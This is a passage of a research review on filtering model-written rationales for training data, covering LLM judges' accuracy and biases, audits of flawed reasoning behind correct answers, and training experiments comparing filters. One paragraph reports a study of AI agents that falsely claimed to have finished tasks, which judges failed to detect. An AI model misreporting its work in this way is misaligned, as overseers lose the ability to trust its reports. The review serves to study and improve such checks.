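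Mittal and Arike recommend o4-mini, partly because it has the largest difference between its detection and false-alarm rates. When precision is the main concern in filtering, it matters more how many times likelier a judge is to accept sound reasoning than flawed reasoning. On single steps, acceptance by DeepSeek-V3.1 multiplies the odds that a step is sound by about 13, compared with 11 for o4-mini and 5 for GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejects three times as many sound steps as o4-mini, so the better choice depends on how many candidates the developer can spare.

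The errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with a lower density of mathematical symbols. When it wrongly accepted a step, its explanation often included the phrase "directly follows". All three judges caught the same 80% of the errors, and at least one judge caught most of the rest. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining judges could raise detection above 98%. But rejecting every step that any judge flagged would raise the false-alarm rate to at least DeepSeek's 30%.

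In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) obtained much worse results with long solutions. They tested a metric that counts a solution only if its answer is correct and a judge approves the reasoning. They used a program to make four edits to each of 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Three judges gave three verdicts per solution, and the majority decided.

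| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer kept | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

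Changing a number in the middle of a rationale had no measurable effect on acceptance, so the judges were useless as a filter for this flaw. The first two judges usually rejected rationales in which only the final answer was wrong. But Qwen3.6 accepted more than half of the wrong answers when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though these rationales contained more errors. For those two judges, agreement between the reasoning and the answer seems to have mattered more than correct mathematics.

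A judge of this kind would probably reject a fence rationale that reaches a count of 11 posts and then gives 12 as the answer, but it might well accept the one that miscounts the posts as 11 and gives 11 as the answer.

Several differences may explain why Mittal and Arike's detection rates were higher. Their judges read shorter solutions, and every altered step was one that human annotators had considered useful. Taşaltı and colleagues changed a randomly chosen number in solutions that could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and did not check by hand whether later steps used that number, so some of the edits may have been harmless. Harmless edits can't explain the result in the last row of the table, where the answer itself is wrong.

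The result also makes high approval rates hard to interpret. In the same study, Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the solutions with correct answers from an older generation of models and 95% of those from a newer generation. The newer models may reason better, or they may only write solutions that agree more closely with their own answers.

### What an attached rationale does to the verdict

A rationale gives the judge more evidence, but it can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess the same answers with and without the rationale. The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23% of them were right. The arrows show the change when the judge also saw the rationale, and the last two columns are calculated from the reported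 shares.

| Judge | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 88% | 50% → 86% | 34% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% → 93% | 77% → 92% | 26% → 24% |
| GPT-4o | 44% → 41% | 30% → 29% | 47% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% → 35% | 45% → 23% | 38% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% → 19% | 29% → 8% | 49% → 69% |

The two weakest judges were much less effective as filters when they read the rationale, and the answers they accepted were hardly more accurate than the unfiltered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the rationales to find errors, but it also became much stricter, rejecting 44% of the right answers compared with 9% without the rationales.

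Strong judges lost this advantage when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the rationales. DeepSeek answered 46% of the questions correctly. When the judges saw its answers without the rationales, 83% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted were right, as were 87% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted. With the rationales, these figures fell to 49% and 52%, and GPT-4o accepted 92% of all the answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's rationales look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

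The judges differed in a similar way on mathematics. In a test with 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, showing Qwen3-8B the rationales raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 53% to 84%. For GPT-4o, the share rose from about 1% to 9%.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the rationales, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They then made one or more of these sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. In this test, 45% of the answers were right.

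| Judge | Original rationale: accepted | Four true sentences at the start | Same, with one made false | Four true sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Interrupting the rationales with true sentences caused most of the drop in acceptance. Making one of those sentences false lowered acceptance by at most five more points, and making more of them false had no consistent effect. The judges therefore reacted much more to the interruption than to false statements. The answers had not changed, so a judge that accepted only 1% of them was rejecting nearly all the correct ones.

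The inserted facts had nothing to do with the question, so a judge deciding only whether the answer was right could reasonably ignore a false one. The test measures how much irrelevant text affects the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of how well judges detect a false fact that the argument depends on. The judges also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead.

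Small judges also err on the lenient side in other tests. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer.

### Checking claims against the source

A judge relies less on its own knowledge if it can compare a claim with its source text. Many pipelines generate questions and answers from a passage but don't record which passage they used. A later check then has to search for a relevant passage and may find the wrong one. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, reports measurements of how much the original passage helps.

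Three Qwen judges were tested on 3,507 dialogue responses from FaithDial, a dataset that labels whether each response is faithful to its source. The table gives the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the filter's precision and R is the share of faithful responses it accepts.

| Judge size | Exact passage | Retrieved passage | Exact passage, checklist | Retrieved passage, checklist | General quality score, no passage |
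|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.568 | 0.513 | 0.291 |
| 27 billion | 0.594 | 0.573 | 0.686 | 0.662 | 0.185 |
| 35 billion | 0.614 | 0.590 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.184 |

In the main method, where the judge checks individual claims, giving it the exact passage instead of a retrieved one added about two points for the two larger judges but made the smallest slightly worse. Giving the judge a checklist of questions helped more, although those runs also used a different acceptance threshold. The best combination accepted only 68% of the faithful responses, and 31% of the responses it accepted were unfaithful.

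The last column shows results for a rubric that covers qualities such as helpfulness and following instructions, so a well-supported answer can still score badly for style. The results were worst with the larger judges, which applied the rubric more strictly and rejected about 85% of the faithful responses.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also generated question-and-answer pairs from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia, and planted flaws in about a fifth of them. In text from the largest generator, the two filters together, with the 35-billion-parameter judge, caught 90% of planted contradictions of the source, 78% of claims that came from the model's memory instead of the passage, and 28% of flaws in instruction quality. In text from the smallest generator, they caught only 26% to 37% of each type.

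The filters reached these detection rates while accepting only 33% to 42% of all samples, so they must have rejected roughly half or more of those without a planted flaw. Some of these rejections probably weren't false alarms, because the samples had natural flaws.

The source check and the quality score rejected largely different samples. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, both rejected only 28% to 32% of the samples that at least one rejected. The overlap was low partly because the quality score rejected many more samples. For the largest generator, the quality score rejected 54% of all samples and 68% of those that failed the source check. It was therefore only slightly more likely to reject an unsupported answer than a randomly chosen one, and could not replace the source check.

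A judge with access to the correct source may still not point out an error. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models played court judges with access to the correct record and a lawyer's argument containing a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but explicitly corrected it in just 9% of cases, or 25% when the prompt stated a duty to check. A filter depends on the model flagging errors, which it may fail to do even when it avoids them in its own answer. The models may have remembered the real case instead of consulting the record.

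A relevant source can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which citation judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify.

### Judges and their own text

A model that judges its own rationales may favour them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, so using a different model from the same developer is a weak safeguard.

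Judges may prefer their own text because it is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers that were about equally predictable to the judge. Some self-preference remained, especially for programming answers. It was stronger for longer answers and for those the judge recognised as its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of text about images.

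Such comparisons can mislead, because a model's own answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple measurements mix bias with real differences in quality. To separate the two, Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models chose sets of story constraints from a shared list and then rated one another's choices. When the judges did not know which model had made a choice, the self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges scored choices higher if they were labelled as their own and lower if they were labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

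These findings are compatible if the preference is mostly for a familiar writing style and labels have an additional effect. A developer can remove the labels, but the style is harder to remove because rationales are free text.

The test by Tu and colleagues suggests that self-preference may be a smaller problem than the rationale itself. Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 62% when it judged them separately with the rationale attached. Two larger Qwen3 models accepted 63% and 65%. But all these judges came from one family, so the comparison can't reveal a preference they share.

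### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors are useful mainly because the researcher knows where they are, and their main weakness is that they may not resemble the errors models make. Most edits alter one part of a sound derivation, so the altered part conflicts with the text around it. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually continues from it, and the later steps fit. The miscounted fence rationale contains no such conflict. Of the edits described here, changing an answer everywhere it appears comes closest to a model's own mistake, and this edit raised Qwen3.6's acceptance of wrong answers from 34% to 54%.

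The way researchers build a test can also make the planted errors too easy to find. Park and colleagues used a judge model to confirm that each error was present and redid the edit when the judge did not confirm it, which may have removed the subtlest cases. Some planted errors make judges look worse than they are, such as omissions that any reader could fill in and altered numbers that affect nothing. Most of the judges were small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do better.

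Studies of natural errors give little reason to think they are easier to detect than planted ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that falsely reported finishing a task. On one benchmark, no combination of judge and prompt distinguished these reports from true ones with an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help. The judges rated honest failures as worse than false successes, apparently because they treated a long series of actions as evidence that the work was done. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and model grading of university-level proofs, found that judges tended not to give a zero to a proof with some coherent mathematics, even if the mathematics was irrelevant to the problem.

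Planted errors are more useful for ruling out a judge than for approving one. A judge that accepts solutions with and without a necessary step equally often can't filter for completeness, even if natural errors differ from the planted ones. Passing the test shows only that a judge can find those particular flaws. Its precision on real candidates also depends on how common each flaw is, which the test can't measure because the researcher chose the mix of errors.

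## Audits of rationales that passed a filter

An audit looks for naturally occurring flaws, rather than planted ones, in rationales that a filter has accepted. Most published audits examine rationales with correct answers, so even a check against the ground truth misses the flaws they find.

### Correct answers to yes-or-no questions

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, had Llama-2 7B answer StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The model reached the correct answer in 59% of its solutions. GPT-4, which was given the relevant facts, judged the rationale valid in only 19% of these correct-answer solutions, or about 11% of all solutions. On 100 rationales, GPT-4's verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

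The format of the questions explains much of this. A model that knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 59%, and about 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The 19% figure comes from one small, old model, so it is a poor estimate for current models.

The researchers then read 100 of the rejected StrategyQA rationales. They found logical errors in 77, factual errors in 46 and no errors in 3. On DROP, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, factual errors were more common than logical ones.

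Their remedy, REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection), is a knockout tournament between eight solutions that all reach the correct answer. In each match, the model that wrote the rationales compares two of them five times, alternating their order, and the majority decides. The researchers used the winners to train a verifier, a model that scores solutions. They tested it on sets of five solutions, only one of which had a valid rationale, so a random choice would be right 20% of the time. On StrategyQA, it chose the valid rationale 39% of the time, compared with 30% for a verifier trained on any solution with a correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the figures were 53% and 39%. Scoring each rationale separately instead of comparing pairs brought almost no gain on StrategyQA.

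When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the number of candidate rationales from 4 to 64 and the comparisons per match from 3 to 20, the winning rationales grew longer and the verifier chose the valid one less often. They warn that repeated comparison amplifies the model's own biases, in this case toward longer text.

A REPS tournament also always produces a winner, even when none of the candidate rationales is valid. For about 18% of the training questions, GPT-4 found no valid rationale among as many as 20 candidates.

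### Better answers and worse reasoning in medicine

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, audited a student model before and after training. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote rationales for training questions from MedQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept the rationales with correct answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They then audited one rationale from each version of the student for each of 1,273 test questions.

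Kimi-K2.6 judged one step at a time, using the question and the correct answer but not the rest of the rationale, so a persuasive overall argument could not influence it. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence and label the step's factual content as correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rates exclude the steps labeled uncertain, about 9% of the total.

| Measure | Original student | Trained student | DeepSeek teacher |
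|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Wrong steps, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps, where both students answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Wrong steps, according to a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The fourth row covers 784 questions. A filter with the known answers would accept all the rationales for these questions, although the judge found more than a third of the trained student's steps wrong. The number of wrong steps grew less than the rates suggest, because the trained student also wrote fewer steps. Wrong steps rose by 28%, from 1,386 to 1,770, while correct steps fell by 40%, from 4,879 to 2,950.

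The clinician checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The sample was stratified, so the raw rates aren't directly comparable with the judge's. After reweighting, the trained student was still 13.3 percentage points worse than the original. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from a model judge, but it is based on one person's review of a small sample.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap:

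- Hiding the correct answer from the judge left error rates of 28.8% and 46.2%.
- The original student tended to write numbered lists and the trained one smooth prose. When a model rewrote each in the other's style, the rates were 26.1% and 47.7%.
- Dividing the text into sentences or into blocks of equal length still left a gap of 13 to 15 points.
- A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, produced a smaller gain in accuracy and a smaller rise in errors, to 41.1%.

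The errors also rose in larger Qwen3 students, though by less, and in a Llama student. On MedMCQA, another medical test, the trained Qwen3-8B student's error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5% with no gain in accuracy.

The effect disappeared in two cases. On ARC-Challenge, where the original student already scored 92.6%, training raised accuracy by two points and hardly changed the error rate (9.2% before and 8.6% after). Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, improved its accuracy on MedQA from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%.

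The result on grade-school mathematics was less clear. Errors rose from 6.7% to 11.3% with almost no change in accuracy, but the teacher's steps were already worse than the original student's, so the student may simply have imitated the teacher.

### Why a correct answer permits false steps

A rationale for a multiple-choice question makes many claims about symptoms, causes and alternative diagnoses, and several of them can be wrong even when the chosen letter is right. Jiang, Peng and colleagues suggest that a capable student learns to write like an expert without learning the facts behind the writing. This would explain the two exceptions, because the ARC rationales were short and closely tied to the answer, and Mistral-7B still had basic skills to learn from the teacher. The researchers call their explanation incomplete, and no experiment has isolated the mechanism.

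Their analysis of the votes shows how accuracy can rise without much new knowledge. Training changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 159 questions. The correct option was already the original student's second choice on 123 of them, so a modest shift in probability was enough to make it the majority answer.

Before it began to reason, the trained student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original student. It therefore did not seem to be choosing an answer first and then defending it, so the problem looks different from the damage caused by showing a generator the answer.

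Data in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the facts in a rationale are true. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, 41.4% of rationales with no false facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. Keeping only rationales that led to correct answers would therefore multiply the odds that a rationale has no false facts by just 1.6. On EntityQuestions, another factual set, it would multiply them by 2.2.

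People who read rationales to supervise a model may not notice when the rationales become less reliable, because the usual warning signs can be missing. After training, the medical student model's rationales were less reliable as a whole, but the model was more accurate, its confidence matched its accuracy better, and it used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before. A cautious step was still about 23 points more likely to be wrong than a confident one, but a reader could not have detected the overall decline from the amount of caution.

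### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

Stronger models make fewer such errors, at least in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Physicists labelled the first false step in most of the solutions, two models debated the labels for every solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error.

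Only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. Eight were in explorations or in steps that the model later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to affect the result. One of the two serious errors was on a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model correctly said that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity.

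Other audits of reasoning models show a similar pattern. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that about 89% of the erroneous steps it examined played no part in deriving the final answer. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined nemotron-3-super's solutions to the 2026 AIME. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was correct, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, and 4.86 when the answer was wrong, 2.31 of them fatal.

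A count of false steps can therefore make an argument look weaker than it is. But an error that leaves the answer correct can still be harmful in training data. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on factual questions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. According to GPT-4.1-mini, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. The researchers collected false facts from rationales with correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question.

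After training had rewarded a false fact, the models chose it 4.8 percentage points more often than before. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.2 points. On trivia questions, the models retained false facts that they had retracted within the same rationale almost exactly as well as those they had not retracted. Correcting a mistake within a rationale may therefore keep the final answer right without stopping a model trained on that rationale from learning the mistake.

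### Missing issues in legal reasoning

In law, a rationale can reach the correct outcome with an incomplete argument. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue for payment after a death, and the court dismisses the claim. Two rationales may both predict the dismissal even if only one addresses whether the death was an accident with an external cause, as the contract requires.

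A model extracted the issues from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A judge then checked which issues each rationale covered and whether its conclusions on them were correct. Half of the ten points depend on the final outcome and half on the issues. The best of 12 models, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71.

Unsupported claims may be much rarer when the model is given the evidence. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), GPT-5-mini found unsupported claims in 3.1% of the rationales chosen as good examples. These rationales answer questions about data tables that contain the information the model needs, whereas medical rationales often rely on the model's memory.

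### The rationales a model is most confident in

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, audited a selection rule that needs no correct answer. They had nine open models write 16 rationales for each problem in six benchmarks. They measured confidence in a rationale r as

C(r) = (1/|T|) Σ P(t),

where T is the set of the least probable 10% of its tokens and P(t) is the probability the model gave to token t. The formula leaves out the other 90% because most of them are easy to predict in any rationale, good or bad. The researchers kept the most confident tenth of each model's rationales on each benchmark and had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample for coherence, factual grounding and two related qualities. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the Filtered Reasoning Score.

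A stricter confidence cutoff raised the average rating for some models and lowered it for others. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average rose from 85.7 for the most confident half to 88.5 for the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the answers in its most confident tenth were correct, the highest share of any model.

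Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's high-confidence rationales were a short solution followed by repetitive text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raised the confidence score. Filtering by confidence alone therefore favours these rationales, though a rule against repeated text might remove many of them.

Selecting by confidence also kept rationales for problems the models usually got wrong. Of the selected rationales, 22.3% came from problems that the model had answered correctly in at most four of its 16 attempts.

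*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rationales in which the model became confident of its answer early had a higher average number of serious flaws on all four benchmarks. The difference was large on CommonsenseQA (0.43 flaws per rationale compared with 0.14) and small on GPQA (2.14 compared with 1.90).

### How far to trust the auditors

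Most of these auditors are models, and the measured error rate depends heavily on which model is used. For the trained medical student model, the share of wrong steps was 50% according to Kimi-K2.6, 26% according to Hunyuan-A13B and 17% according to GLM-4-32B. The two smaller judges checked only a subset of the questions and gave no verdict on more than half of the steps.

Model auditors can be more lenient or stricter than human ones. In the legal study, a model often gave rationales credit for issues that, according to lawyers, the rationales had missed or decided wrongly. *Dual Optimal* (2026) audits open-ended dialogue data that had passed a model's check and a human review. Its model auditor reported more flaws than its human auditor on all nine criteria, though neither found a flaw rate above 4.1% on any criterion.

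Human annotators also disagree with each other. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step had the first error. The researchers dropped the study's coherence rating because 92% of the answers were the same. The model judge used by Pathak and colleagues gave nearly interchangeable scores for coherence and two other qualities (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), while its scores for factual grounding were largely separate. These last two results suggest that a coherence score adds little information about what is wrong with a rationale.

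Reviewers agree more when they answer specific questions. Two groups of lawyers who checked legal rationales issue by issue reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the strongest model judges and the lawyers was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74.

Paired comparisons are more reliable than absolute rates. A judge that is too strict with everything raises the measured error rates of both students, but usually doesn't change which student has the higher rate. All four combinations of judge and prompt in the medical audit found more errors after training. Pairing doesn't remove a bias towards something that differs between the two sets, such as writing style, so the style swap was necessary. The two smaller judges add less support than they seem to, because their gaps shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points if every step they left unjudged was correct.

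*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that an intervention improves reasoning while making a model less factually reliable. The medical audit supports a narrower claim, because it found that answers improved while the reasoning got worse.

### Filters without the correct answer

A majority vote lets through the same false steps as an answer check when the majority answer is correct, and worse rationales when the majority answer is wrong. On the 207 medical questions that both students got wrong, the judge rejected 74.8% of the trained student's steps, twice the rate on questions that both got right.

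Judges that read the reasoning can catch some of these errors without knowing the answer, although Taşaltı and colleagues found that their judges missed altered numbers in the middle of a solution. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics solutions unaided. The best, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones, so keeping only the solutions it passed would multiply the odds that a solution is sound by about 3.5. Filtering with Qwen3-32B would multiply them by only 1.2. On average, the eight models flagged about half of the solutions that had a correct answer but contained an error.

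Giving the judge a pseudo-label can be worse than giving it no answer. In a second experiment, the researchers took 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when the judges worked unaided. For Fable 5, it fell from 83% to 19%. In 55% of the cases where a judge had found the exact first error unaided, it passed the solution after being told the answer was correct. A pipeline that shows its judge the majority answer as a reference would mislead it in the same way whenever the majority is wrong.

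Direct audits of data selected without an answer key are rare. *X-Coder* (2026) generated programming tasks and used voting to choose the tests and solutions. A human check of 150 tasks found that 12.7% of the chosen solutions were wrong and 10% of the tasks were not well defined. The voted test results were also wrong for 12.7% of tasks, and 94% of those errors came from a single fault that a simple rule could detect. Programming is a favourable case because a developer can run the programs and compare their outputs.

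Another check that needs no answer key is to hide a rationale's last line and see whether a model reaches the same answer from the remaining reasoning. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) applied this check to 26,584 rationales written to explain students' wrong answers. Although 67.3% received the top rating for realism, only 42.9% led the model to the answer they were supposed to explain. The check can expose plausible rationales that don't support their conclusions. It doesn't test whether the conclusion is true, and every rationale that passed in this experiment led to a wrong answer.

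## Training experiments that compare filters

Removing flawed rationales doesn't necessarily produce a better student, because the filter may also discard useful examples, or the flaws may do little harm in training. The direct test is to train several students on data that differ only in the filter and compare the results.

### Answer filtering in OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts project builds public datasets for training reasoning models. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,000 experiments on the stages of the project's pipeline, from choosing questions to choosing a generator. In the filtering experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales used to train the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers averaged each trained student's scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

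For each subject, they generated 63,200 responses, 16 per question. They applied a filter and drew 31,600 training examples from the responses that passed, so every filtered dataset was the same size. For comparison, they trained one student on a random 31,600 responses and another on all 63,200.

None of the filters used correct answers. For verification, GPT-4o-mini read a question and a response and judged whether the answer was correct. For majority consensus, the same model read all 16 responses and picked those with the most common answer. When the responses were programs, it judged which ones would behave the same way by reading them. Another filter used fastText, a simple text classifier, which the researchers had trained to prefer DeepSeek-R1's responses to GPT-4o-mini's.

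| Training data | Programming questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 responses | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Majority consensus | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini verification | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| FastText classifier | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 responses | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Long paragraphs removed | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

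Each average has a standard error of 0.4 or 0.5 points. Compared with the random half, majority consensus raised the average by 1.5 points on the programming data and lowered it by 0.6 on mathematics and 0.8 on science. Verification raised it by 0.9 points on programming and lowered it by 1.6 on mathematics and 0.9 on science. So neither filter reliably chose better rationales than random selection.

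To decide whether to filter at all, developers need to compare each filter with the full set of 63,200 responses. No filter beat the full set by more than 0.1 points in any subject, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe, although an earlier OpenThoughts dataset had used answer matching and program tests. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, and the student trained on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME.

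Other choices mattered more. Selecting programming questions that a model rated as harder raised the average by 3.3 points over a random selection. Selecting the mathematics questions that got the longest responses raised the average by 6.7 points. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the generator added 1.9 points for programming and 2.6 for mathematics, even though QwQ-32B scores lower on several of the benchmarks.

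These results are evidence against the filters in the table, but not against accurate filters in general. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker reasoner than DeepSeek-R1, so it was often checking work that it could not have produced. The experiment also had no student trained on responses filtered with the correct answers, so it can't show how much a perfect answer check would have helped.

Filtering by form can hurt performance. In the last row, removing long paragraphs, as DeepSeek's developers did, lowered the average for the programming data by 9.5 points compared with the random half.

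### Filtering agent trajectories

For AI agents, *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a very large benefit from filtering. The developers took chains of related pull requests (proposed code changes) from public software projects and had GLM-4.6 do the same work step by step. The resulting trajectories, which record the agent's reasoning and actions, averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls in the main dataset. The developers then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories.

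The developers' filter used the ground truth. GLM-4.6 compared the agent's code with the change the project's programmers had made and scored it from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received comments and could revise its work up to three times. The developers discarded trajectories that still scored below 0.8.

They compared training with and without this rejection sampling, listing 1,181 queries for each run.

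| Benchmark | GLM-4.6 before training | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (using tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
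| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Training on filtered data produced a score 0.216 higher than training on unfiltered data, but nearly all of that difference came from the unfiltered data making the model worse. Filtered data raised the score only 0.016 above the untrained model's, and the whole gain came from SciCode. The average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.485.

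The collapse without the filter is larger than wrong code alone should cause. A model trained on a fair sample of its own output should change little on average, because training pushes it towards probabilities it already has. The unfiltered trajectories may have contained something worse than ordinary mistakes, such as broken tool use, or the training may have been unstable. Fine-tuning also seems to damage GLM-4.6 easily. In the paper's main comparison, which used a slightly different set of benchmarks, training on each of three outside datasets lowered its average score from 0.441 to between 0.281 and 0.436. If the unfiltered trajectories also skipped the rounds of revision, the comparison measures the effect of revision as well as filtering.

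### Why the two results differ

One likely reason is the relation between generator and student. In OpenThoughts, a small student learned from a much stronger model, and even a rationale with a wrong answer could teach it how to break down a problem or check a step. GLM-4.6 had nothing to learn from an unselected sample of its own output, so any gain had to come from the selection. Lee and Liang's self-training experiment fits this pattern, since training on unfiltered output made their model worse at programming.

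The judge that could see the real code change also had a much easier task than GPT-4o-mini, which had to check olympiad mathematics unaided.

How much a filter helps also depends on the share of bad candidates. If 90% of the rationales are sound, a judge that accepts 95% of sound ones and 60% of flawed ones raises precision only from 90% to 93%. If only 20% are sound and a reference cuts the judge's false accept rate to 5%, precision rises from 20% to 83%. Bad trajectories were probably common in *daVinci-Agency*, since the agent's success rates forced the developers to limit each chain to five pull requests.

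Finally, mistakes may do more harm in agent tasks than in mathematics. A mathematics rationale with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of valid steps. But in a chain of pull requests, the agent starts each stage from the code it left in the previous one, so an early mistake can spoil many later actions, and the student learns to imitate all of them.

Neither project varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

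### What filtering may cost in diversity

Even a perfect answer check shifts the data towards easy questions, because the generator solves them more often. Guha and colleagues found that harder questions made better training data, so this shift could cancel some of the benefit of removing mistakes. A filter can also narrow the range of methods in the data, for example if a judge rejects unusual but valid solutions.

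This could explain why filtering had so little effect in OpenThoughts, but the evidence is indirect. Keeping the shortest 8 of 16 responses does not change the mix of questions, and on mathematics this filter scored about the same as majority consensus (41.1 and 41.0).

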